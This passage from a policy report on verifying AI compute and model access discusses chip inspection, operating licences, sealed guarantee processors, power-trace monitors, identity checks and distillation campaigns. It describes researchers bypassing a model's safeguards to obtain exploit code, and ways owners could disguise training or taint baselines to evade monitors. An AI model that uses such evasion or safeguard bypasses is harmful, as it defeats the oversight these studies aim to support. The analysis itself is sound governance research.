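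- The owner cannot replace or clean up a chip after learning that the inspectors have chosen it.
- Every chip that broke the rule holds evidence of this, and the inspectors recognise it.
- The offending chips really are at least 1% of the total, and the total is much larger than 300.

The third assumption is not quite true in Shavit's scheme, because the copies happen at random. In his worked example, a chip makes one every ten days on average. A chip that spends 30 days on a forbidden run has a 95% chance (1 − e^−3) of holding at least one incriminating hash, and the sample of 300 still succeeds 94% of the time. If the chip spends only a week on the run, its chance drops to 50% and the sample's success rate to 78%.

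The 1% figure matters even more, because the 3,200 chips that could perform 10^25 FLOP in 90 days are 1% of a stock of 320,000 but only 0.032% of a stock of ten million. With the larger stock, inspectors would have to check about 9,400 chips for a 95% chance of finding one of the 3,200. Companies or governments could make detection harder by each contributing a few chips to a shared run. To address this, Shavit proposes treating all the world's chips as a single stock, which requires a great many inspections.

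His estimate assumes a threshold of about 10^25 FLOP and ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would need to check about 232,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate applies to runs that reach twice the threshold, because a hash from the first half of such a run could equally come from a run that stopped before the threshold. The staffing looks manageable, and making the evidence on each chip reliable is the harder problem.

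### Licences that run out

Inspectors find violations afterwards, when the developer may already have copied the finished model. A time-limited operating licence can stop a chip from working in the first place. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a version that a firmware update could add to existing chips:

1. The regulator signs a small file that contains a chip's identity, a licence number and a permitted number of clock cycles.
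2. The chip checks the signature and the identity, and makes sure that it has not used this licence before.
3. It permanently records the licence number and adds the cycles to its allowance.
4. It counts the allowance down as it works, and stops at zero until it receives another licence.

Petrie's sample licence permits 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second would use up in about a week. The chip does not have to be online, because the owner can collect licences elsewhere and load them by hand. A smuggled chip would stop working when its last licence ran out, even if nobody knew where it was. Location checks can't do this, because a chip that doesn't respond to them keeps computing.

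This licence controls whether a chip runs but doesn't restrict what the chip is used for, so a regulator who wants to stop one dangerous project has to learn about it some other way and then refuse to renew the licences for all the chips involved.

Owners might try to reinstall older firmware, use a licence twice or save up licences for later. The first two have standard defences, and Nvidia's product documentation suggests that the H100 has the necessary features. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months to develop and a sturdier version six months, though he had no access to the chip's internal design. Nvidia set a partial precedent in 2021, when it used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its GPUs.

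Firmware protects less well against an owner with laboratory equipment, who may need to defeat only one check. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) therefore proposes spreading thousands of small checking circuits across each new chip. Each would control some necessary part of the chip's work, such as additions, so an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the logic around them. One circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

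Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors leaves engineers little room to add defences against known physical attacks. But even if each circuit were three times as large, they would take up only 1.5% of the chip, so needing more transistors seems more likely to delay the design than to rule it out.

The signing key is a bigger worry because anyone who stole it could unlock every chip that accepts it, and if the authority lost every copy, all those chips would stop for good. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign together. Licences would also have to last at least a few days, or an ordinary network failure could shut down a data centre.

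### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* (FlexHEG) would combine metering, training checks and licences in one device. The device would hold an AI chip and a small second computer, the *guarantee processor*, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could therefore record the work, check it against a rule or block it.

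The record is a set of signed receipts. Suppose three chips perform 2 × 10^21, 3 × 10^21 and 4 × 10^21 FLOP on the same model. Each chip's guarantee processor attaches a receipt to the results it passes on, and the receipts add up to 9 × 10^21 FLOP. The final receipt can be limited to showing that the model took less than the threshold of 10^22 FLOP, so the regulator learns nothing about the model's data or design.

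Receipts also solve the meter's main problem, because they follow a model from chip to chip. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a company could even use them to show that it has not secretly trained a model, if the receipts for its permitted work account for all the computing its chips could have performed.

The guarantee processor could enforce a rule by, for example, stopping a training run that exceeds a compute limit without the required safety tests. The parties to an agreement could change the rules by jointly signing a software update. The designers suggest that a guarantee processor might block a chip that has gone three months without an update, so updates would work much like operating licences.

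All this depends on the enclosure around the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes walls with a fine conductive mesh inside. Cutting the mesh changes its electrical properties, and the device then erases its keys or destroys the chip. The enclosure also has to let out the heat of a chip that can draw 1,200 watts. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four security devices on the market had the highest rating under the American standard for such enclosures. Nobody had publicly broken into those four, but Petrie and Aarne thought a national government could probably break into even the best enclosures then available.

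A quicker option is to put the guarantee processor in the network card that connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting the traffic there would take computing power equal to about 0.5% of an H100's, compared with 11% for encrypting all the traffic between the chip and its memory. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one FlexHEG version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. However, an owner can more easily remove something that was added later.

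A FlexHEG device can enforce a limit on FLOP, but even better engineering will not let it enforce a ban on malicious use. A model that searches software for security flaws performs the same calculations whether its user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

### Tests from outside the chip

Researchers have made more progress with a simpler approach, measuring a chip's electricity supply. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He first recorded the chip in its permitted uses, running a finished model or sitting idle. Software trained on those recordings then flagged everything else, without needing any examples of forbidden training.

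The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, Kimpson hid short bursts of training among permitted work. The monitor detected all 188 bursts he counted, after a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

In two other tests from 2026, software learned from examples to recognise training. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97% accuracy with measurements of electrical current, while Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% with data from the chips' own sensors. Both did worse against some disguises their software had not seen before, and detection fell as low as 43% in one case. Gargiulo and Kulp largely fixed the problem by adding a second check. Looking for anything unfamiliar therefore seems more promising than trying to anticipate every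 disguise.

Kimpson's result comes from one chip and a model with only 168 million parameters, and nobody in the experiment adjusted a disguise after seeing what the monitor caught. The method also depends on recordings that contain only permitted work. If the owner mixed training into them, the monitor could later miss hidden training without any sign that it was failing. At the same false alarm rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine signals from many chips before they could act on them.

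Network traffic is another source of evidence outside the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records the data entering and leaving a group of chips so that both sides can check it later. The design is only schematic, but neither side would have to trust the other's processors.

### Which mechanisms are ready

In April 2026, Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Some appear at more than one level, because a basic version may be ready long before a secure one.

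| Rating | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, rough power monitoring, physical inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | KYC checks, chip registers, location checks by software |
| Needs research | On-chip metering, Shavit's training checks, hardware off-switches, FlexHEG |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties sign |

These ratings are one researcher's reading of the published literature, and some are already out of date. Know-your-customer checks, for instance, became part of the American rule on remote access in November. Ansari found no study of how often power monitoring misclassifies other work as training, but Kimpson has since published false alarm rates for a single chip.

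The mechanisms most useful for an international treaty are mostly in the bottom half of the table. A government regulating its own companies can demand their records, send inspectors and prosecute anyone who lies, so fairly simple technology is enough. Under a treaty, the suspected party may be a government that owns the chips, controls the building and has laboratories that can attack the hardware. It will also refuse to show a rival its most valuable models. The other side therefore needs evidence that is hard to forge and reveals very little, and the technology to produce it is much harder to build than a billing system.

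Physical inspection is the main exception, since it is both ready and useful for a treaty. Governments that badly wanted an agreement could therefore start without FlexHEG, but they would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive sites.

Ansari argues that hardware that reveals tampering without preventing it may be enough even against a well-equipped government, because physical attacks are too laborious to repeat on thousands of chips. A government could do more damage by introducing a flaw in the design or at the factory, because every chip would then have it.

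### How long new chips take to replace old ones

A mechanism built into new chips doesn't affect those already in use. Petrie and Aarne estimated in 2025 that adding FlexHEG to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. They also cited data from the research institute Epoch AI suggesting that an old generation of chips stops being useful for the most advanced AI 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one is launched. The two periods add up to 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if manufacturers started in January 2027, chips without FlexHEG would stop being useful for the most advanced AI between late 2030 and late 2034.

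The estimate depends on how fast the industry grows. If the world's AI computing power doubles every year and all the new chips have the mechanism, chips without it will provide one-eighth of the total after three years. If the total grows by only 50% a year, they will still provide about 30%.

Old chips also keep working after they are no longer competitive. Shavit notes that anyone who gathers enough of them can train a model without leaving a record, which sets a lower limit on the size of the training runs that a government can reliably detect. The government would supervise the largest runs first and might never supervise smaller ones.

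Ansari warns of a second deadline, between 2032 and 2036, when chipmaking may become less concentrated. Firmware updates and sensors on power cables are less secure than new chips, but they can cover much of the existing stock before then.

### Whether to stop at reporting

The same hardware can often either report a violation or prevent it. A chip that meters its use can also be set to stop at a certain total, and a guarantee processor can either sign a receipt or block the work. There are several good arguments for using the hardware only to report.

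A chip that only reports its use needs less security than one that enforces a rule. Petrie and Aarne explain that an enclosure used for verification only has to show afterwards that someone opened it. An enclosure used for enforcement has to disable the chip before the intruder can get around the rule, which may require a battery, constantly active sensors and a way to destroy an expensive chip.

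Mistakes also do less harm when people decide how to respond. If a monitor like Kimpson's raises a false alarm, an inspector can ask the owner for an explanation. If the monitor switched the chips off automatically, false alarms would keep interrupting legitimate work. People can also weigh evidence about a model's purpose, which a chip cannot determine.

Finally, chips that only report their use give governments less power to abuse than chips that limit it. The FlexHEG designers argue that a system used only for verification would give states no new coercive power. They also think governments could see binding rules inside their chips as a violation of sovereignty, even if they did not fear remote shutdown.

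But reports deter only people who can be punished. A smuggler in an unknown building has no reason to send them, and a government that has decided to leave a treaty may not care what they show. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, therefore favours chips that disable themselves when their licence expires or when they detect tampering or an unauthorised move. These measures are meant to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, not to provide perfect security.

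That is a strong argument for licences on exported chips, where diversion is the main risk. The argument is much weaker for a known data centre, because inspectors can visit it and a court can fine its owner. Congress has so far leaned towards reporting, even for exports. The audits, company statements and location signals in Huizenga's June amendment would alert officials that a chip may have gone missing, but would not stop it from working.

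## Identity checks for access to AI models

Chips can't reveal what a user intends, and cloud providers usually have to ask the customer. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can judge intent more easily, because it can read each request and knows which account sent it. It can also refuse to answer.

### How an account makes use traceable

People use a closed model through an app or through an *application programming interface* (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model. The software attaches an *API key*, a long secret string that the developer issued to the account. Tracing a request then takes up to four steps:

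1. The developer's log shows the key, the time and the IP address the request came from, often with the request and the answer.
2. The key belongs to an account.
3. The account has an email address and a means of payment.
4. If the developer has checked an identity document, the account also leads to a named person or a registered company.

The first three steps mostly use records that developers already need for billing and security, but developers can choose to keep more. Anthropic required customers of its Fable 5 model to accept 30 days of data retention so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said this carried "real costs" with customers.

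Account records identify the account holder, who may not be the user, just as a licence plate identifies a car's owner, who may not be the driver. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's API keys during a break-in and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The account records would at first have led investigators to the company whose keys were stolen.

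### OpenAI's checks

In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations to be verified before they could use some advanced models through its API, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now describes a business check and an identity check, and some products require both. For the business check, an organisation gives its legal name, its address and, if asked, a tax or registration number and official documents, which OpenAI may compare with public registers. For the identity check, a person photographs an original government ID and sometimes takes a selfie. OpenAI does not accept scans, digital driving licences or licence plates.

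OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation. This limit is important for tracing, because without it someone could verify thousands of accounts with one passport. Customers who fail the check keep their existing access, but OpenAI will not override the result or explain it in detail.

The company is stricter about cybersecurity. A request to analyse a piece of malware looks much the same whether it comes from a hospital's security team or from a criminal, so a model that refuses every suspicious request is not much use to defenders. OpenAI's Daybreak programme, formerly Trusted Access for Cyber, relaxes the refusals for customers it has vetted. OpenAI divides access into three levels:

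| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can have it | Any customer | Approved individuals and organisations | Approved organisations |
| Main uses | Secure coding, code review, patching | Malware analysis, incident response | Authorised security tests, vulnerability research |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
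| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Separate approval |

Individuals who want Daybreak Blue must be adults in a supported region, pay for a plan and prove their identity. They must also sign in with a physical security key. When a user registers the key, it sends OpenAI signed information about what model of key it is, much like an attestation from a chip. OpenAI can then confirm that nobody can copy the login credential to another device. This means a thief needs more than a password, and a group of strangers can't easily share one approved account. Members who don't set up the key go back to standard access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

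For GPT-6 Cyber, an organisation's API requests must also come from IP addresses on an approved list. OpenAI forbids all Daybreak customers from reselling their access or building it into products for their own customers. If they did, OpenAI would know who its customer was but not who was using the model, as happens when companies rent out chips they have rented themselves.

Identity checks can fail if the system that runs them is faulty. After a technical fault in OpenAI's verification process affected some individual Daybreak Blue accounts, the company removed their access and told the users to reapply. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect the scheme to prevent all misuse.

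### Anthropic's checks

Anthropic asks some users for a physical photo ID and a live selfie when they want certain capabilities or during routine checks. Organisations must also give a legal name, an address and a registration number. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an outside company, Persona, collects and stores the images, and Anthropic can look them up when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal.

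For age checks, Anthropic uses another contractor, Yoti, which estimates the user's age from a selfie or reads it from an ID, deletes the images and tells Anthropic only whether the person passed. Anthropic therefore could not use this check to trace anyone. The age check is close to Lessig's minimal ID, while the Persona check is closer to handing over the wallet. They differ because enforcing an age rule requires only one fact about the user, while investigating a cyberattack requires a name.

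Anthropic also refuses some customers because of who owns them. It had long barred use of its models in China and other regions it calls unsupported, but Chinese companies got around this through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025 it extended the ban to any organisation subject to control from an unsupported region, including those more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based there. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that such companies can be legally compelled to share data or help intelligence services, and that they could use Claude, Anthropic's model, to improve competing models. The Decoder cites a Financial Times report that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be affected.

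Anthropic's test resembles the ultimate-parent test in the American rule on renting chips, but Anthropic adopted its version 14 months earlier. Customers can evade both tests by hiding their real owners.

Anthropic reserves its least restricted model for selected partners. On 9 June 2026 it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its cyberdefence programme.

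### An order to exclude foreigners

Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, whether they were abroad or in the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off all users, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

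This is Lessig's Pennsylvania problem on a much larger scale, except that a company rather than the state had to decide how widely to apply the rule. Anthropic said it had deployed the recalled model to hundreds of millions of people.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same, but it trained an additional filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 to go to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned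 the next day.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers this the first known American use of export controls against a specific frontier model. The firm's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to identify which staff are foreign nationals and which systems could send requests to a controlled model. That would be a lot of work for a company with Claude built into its sales software, programming tools and a few automated agents.

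The identity checks that OpenAI and Anthropic now use would solve only part of this problem. Both companies accept driving licences, which generally do not show nationality. Checking a business does not establish the nationality of each employee who uses its account. To apply a similar order selectively, a developer would need to collect passports or equivalent evidence from individual users in advance, including users of other companies' products.

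### Who wanted the checks

AI companies started checking identities before any government required it. OpenAI's organisation checks and Anthropic's ownership rule both date from 2025. Both companies had commercial reasons, as they wanted to stop rivals from copying their models and to sell powerful cybersecurity tools without supplying them to criminals. Anthropic says it checks identities to prevent abuse, enforce its own policies and meet legal obligations, but doesn't say which laws it means.

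Official pressure became much stronger in 2026. Besides the order to Anthropic, the US government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). But none of the commitments Anthropic published after the dispute requires it to identify its users. They cover early government access to models, sharing information about security failures, joint research and a common industry standard. The government seems to have been more interested in the strength of the safeguards and in approving who received Mythos 5.

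The order still gave every developer a reason to know more about its customers, because a developer that can tell Americans from foreigners would lose less business under a similar order. Lessig expected governments to spread identification through this kind of indirect pressure. He also suggested using liability, which is harder to find in the history of these schemes, although fear of lawsuits may well have played some part.

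### Copying a model through false accounts

*Distillation* means training one AI model on the answers of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A competitor can also distill a closed model by sending it a huge number of questions and training on the replies, which costs much less than developing the same abilities independently.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI reported similar campaigns that month. According to Lawfare, Anthropic later told American lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million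 exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

The Alibaba figures average about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day. A keen programmer could easily send that many requests, so a per-account limit low enough to catch much of this traffic would also restrict ordinary customers. Anthropic instead looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of variations on one question.

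These methods traced some of the activity well. Anthropic says it linked the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, and it found the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. But tracing did not stop the copying. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The companies bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned.

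According to *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic reported even larger figures in September, with almost 200 million exchanges in five campaigns. Anthropic attributes one of these campaigns, which had 151 million exchanges between May and July, to Alibaba.

Detection did little to deter copying here, because the usual penalty was the loss of an account that was cheap to replace. Even perfect detection would have left the copying profitable if it came only after the copier had collected the answers. The companies behind the accounts were also in China, where American courts have little power over them.

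The campaigns provide less evidence about how well document checks work, because most Claude accounts didn't need one. Anthropic found that the operators most often exploited its programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups, and it has tightened verification for those. If every account needed a different person's passport and face, 25,000 accounts would require 25,000 willing or deceived people. This requirement would make such campaigns considerably more expensive, but it would also mean checking millions of honest customers.

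In a joint advisory on distillation (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, as well as the three companies Anthropic had already accused. They advise developers to monitor accounts for unusual behaviour, share what they find with one another and with cloud companies, and subtly change the answers they give suspected copiers. They do not recommend identity checks for all customers. Changing the answers could be quite effective, but customers wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers without knowing it.

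Some of these claims call for caution. Anthropic supports strict export controls and uses the campaigns to argue for them. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much a copied model improved, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how important distillation is to Chinese AI as a whole. The agencies' advisory also says that DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The error suggests that somebody compiled the list carelessly, but it doesn't undermine the general accusation, for which Anthropic has its own evidence.

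### Models that anyone can download

The measures described so far depend on a company that controls the user's access to the model. With an open-weight model, that control ends when someone downloads the files. Whoever runs them needs no account or API key, and the developer receives no log of their requests. Users can also train the model further to remove its refusals, just as programmers could have removed the French government's spying function from Netscape's open code.

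The agencies' advisory lists gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources. OpenAI published this small model with open weights in 2025, so anyone can copy it without a false account.

How much identity checks matter depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In late 2026, the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are some months behind. With a six-month lag, for example, a capability that OpenAI offered only to verified security teams in December would be available for anyone to download the following June. Identity checks at closed developers therefore mostly delay access, though the delay may be valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems.

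The dispute over Fable 5 shows how small the gap between closed and open-weight models can be for some tasks. When Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's open-weight K2 series, also found them and wrote the same demonstration of how to exploit one. Anthropic says these were routine tasks and Mythos 5 can do far more. If so, identity checks are very useful for the most advanced capabilities but do little to restrict what downloadable models can already do.

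Distillation also makes the gap harder to maintain. If a company copies a closed model's abilities into an open-weight one, anyone who downloads the files can use those abilities without an account or logging. Anthropic adds that the copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

Large open-weight models still need powerful chips, so many users rent chips from cloud providers, which can check who their customers are. But one copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips, while the American rule on remote access applies only from about 750 H100s upward. A small group running a downloaded model would be far below that threshold.

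### Identifiers for AI agents

An *AI agent* is a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, such as ordering goods or changing a company's database. The developer may know whose account the agent runs on, but the operators of the websites it visits usually don't. If the agent places a fraudulent order, the IP address the shop records may belong to the developer's data centre.

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), AI governance researcher Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving agents identifiers, an idea they developed later that year in *IDs for AI Systems*. Each identifier would belong to one running instance of a system, such as a single session, because thousands of people may be using the same model at once for different purposes. Other parties could use the identifier to look up information about that instance. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues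 added *identity binding*, which ties an agent's actions to a person or company that the law can hold responsible.

The identifier would work like a licence plate if someone kept the register and controlled access to it. A shop might learn only that a responsible person exists, while a court could find out who that person is. This arrangement is again close to Lessig's minimal ID.

Companies have adopted parts of the idea. In 2025 OpenAI began adding digital signatures to the web requests of its ChatGPT agent, so websites can confirm that a request comes from the agent. The signature identifies OpenAI's agent but not the customer who gave the instructions, so a website still has to ask OpenAI who the customer is. The same year, Visa announced a protocol that lets shopping agents identify themselves to merchants with signed messages. Purchases are a promising place to start, because payment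 cards are already linked to account holders.

Shops could encourage adoption by turning away agents without an identifier, and adoption might then reach Lessig's tipping point and keep spreading on its own. But someone can run an open-weight agent on their own machine and have it use an ordinary browser, so that it looks like a human customer. To keep such agents out, a shop would have to ask its human customers to identify themselves too.

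## Who holds the keys and the records

Identifying a chip, a cloud customer or an AI agent is useful only if somebody keeps a register linking it to a responsible person. Whoever runs a tracking system for chips may also control the keys used to authenticate a chip's replies, and perhaps be able to switch the chip off. Two systems built on the same hardware can therefore give very different people power over a chip's owner.

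### Which keys matter

A system for checking chips can involve several keys, and stealing them does very different amounts of damage.

- **The device key** sits inside one chip and signs its replies, so a thief who extracts it can impersonate only that chip.
- **The certifying key** lets the manufacturer vouch for the list of genuine chips. A thief could use it to add invented chips to the list.
- **The firmware key** signs updates to the chip's built-in software. Its holder can change what the chip reports and possibly whether it runs.
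- **The licence key** exists only if chips need operating licences. Its holder can stop chips by refusing to renew them.

Nvidia already has much of this power. It writes the firmware for its chips, and James Petrie told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the processors contain the key needed for location checks. A tracking law would mainly change what the firmware has to do and who keeps the resulting records.

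### Four possible holders

| Holder | Advantage | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturer | Already has the keys and knows its direct customers | Learns about customers' operations, and may lose sales by reporting them |
| Exporting state | Can compare records with export licences and investigate | Can reuse the records, or threaten foreign users if it also has an off-switch |
| Customer | Decides what to reveal | Can withhold evidence of smuggling |
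| Independent body | Has no chips to sell | Needs funding, good security and the trust of both sides |

Under Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, the manufacturer holds the records and the state can audit them. Nvidia is also looking outside the company for a chief compliance officer, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). The officer will report to both the board and the chief executive, Jensen Huang, and so will not be fully independent of the people responsible for sales.

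Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen propose a different arrangement in *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They would make a single organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. This could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. In each case, they recommend that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

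This would deal with Nvidia's commercial conflict of interest better than a new compliance officer would. It would do less to reassure a foreign government, which would still see the system as accountable to the US government.

The power to set a chip's rules can also be shared. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which describes the sealed FlexHEG device and its guarantee processor, says this power could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. An owner could make a "binding commitment", a rule it adopts voluntarily but cannot remove for a fixed period.

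Shared control is much safer for changing rules than for renewing permission to operate. If five governments share control and a new rule needs three signatures, no single government can add a secret restriction. But if the chips also need regular licences with three signatures, any three governments can shut them all down by refusing to sign, because only two signatories would remain.

### Could attackers use the tracking function?

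The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American policy group, argued against the Senate's 2025 version of the Chip Security Act on security grounds. American companies would sell the same chips at home and to allies, so an attacker who found a flaw in the tracking function might learn the location of chips in military systems or critical infrastructure. The attacker might also disable the chips, and people could die if a hospital depended on them. Older chips could keep the flaw after manufacturers had fixed it in newer ones.

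The Center's argument about disabled chips relies on the Senate bill's instruction to study ways of altering illegally acquired chips, which the Center treats as a requirement that manufacturers install a kill switch. Huizenga's June 2026 amendment dropped that subject, which weakens this part of the Center's case. The risk to location data remains, especially if manufacturers put the same firmware in chips for every market.

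In August 2025, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denied that its chips contained hidden access points or remote off-switches and argued that they never should. Nvidia called a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control," compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake, and cited the Clipper chip. But it accepted monitoring software that customers know about, on the grounds that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors."

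The Action Fund quotes this sentence in defence of location checks. It mainly answers the security objection by arguing that verification can be separate from control. Software that answers a timed message does not need to read the chip's data or be able to slow the chip down. A chip moved to another country would keep working as before. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also distinguishes location checks from operating licences, and reserves licences for higher risks or less trusted owners.

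This is a good answer to the claim that tracking requires a kill switch, but it is less reassuring about the future, because a location check can easily be used to trigger a shutdown. Brass and Aarne list "region locking" among the possible responses to a failed check, and compare it to printers that reject ink cartridges from another region. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, a supplier of security processors suggests that a chip could check its distance from trusted servers as it starts up. It would then be a small step to make the chip refuse to start if the check failed.

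The owner's protection therefore depends on who can sign firmware updates and whether the owner can refuse them. Hardware can also help protect the owner. In the FlexHEG design, the circuit that erases a chip's keys when someone opens the enclosure is separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger the erasure remotely.

Nvidia's distinction between optional software and hardwired controls has become harder to apply. In December 2025, Nvidia advertised its fleet software as "Opt-In", and Mujtaba reported in *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* that it had no kill switch. A year later, Nvidia made the tool compulsory for foreign neoclouds, though it is still software and not a hardwired control.

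Separating verification from control also does not protect the records. The Salt Typhoon hackers did serious damage by stealing phone records, without having to switch off anyone's phone. The best protection against this kind of theft is to collect fewer records.

### When a signature scheme has to be replaced

All these designs depend on digital signatures. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so the statement does not show whether the signatures in AI chips are affected. The companies said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the federal government's *post-quantum* standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. They plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half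 of 2027, instead of several years from now.

If the mathematics behind a signature scheme failed badly enough, an attacker might be able to forge signatures for every chip that used it, without physical access to any of them. Chip designers should therefore make sure they can replace the scheme. A firmware update can replace one that runs in software, but one fixed in silicon cannot be changed during the chip's life.

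The update needs a signature that the chip still trusts, so the manufacturer has to prepare the replacement before the old signature scheme fails. Owners face a dilemma because a company that can repair a chip's security remotely can usually also give the chip new functions.

### China and the H20

The H20 is a weaker Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. In July 2025, a few weeks after the Trump administration reversed a restriction on selling it there, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors. The regulator said American experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely, according to a report that the security expert Schneier (2025) quotes in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*. Nvidia published its denial the following week in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's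 *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

Transformer wrote that the Chip Security Act, which senators had introduced that May, had probably added to the Chinese concerns. If so, a proposal was enough to cause trouble for a chip that the law did not yet cover.

After security reviews, Chinese officials then blocked domestic technology companies from buying Nvidia hardware, according to the financial site Parameter. By July 2026, Beijing was reportedly ready to allow limited purchases of the more powerful H200. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) said this would "temporarily ease the training bottleneck", but that China still wanted to become self-sufficient. In November, hundreds of thousands of H200s sat unused in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved their import to the mainland, according to CNews' *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны* (2026).

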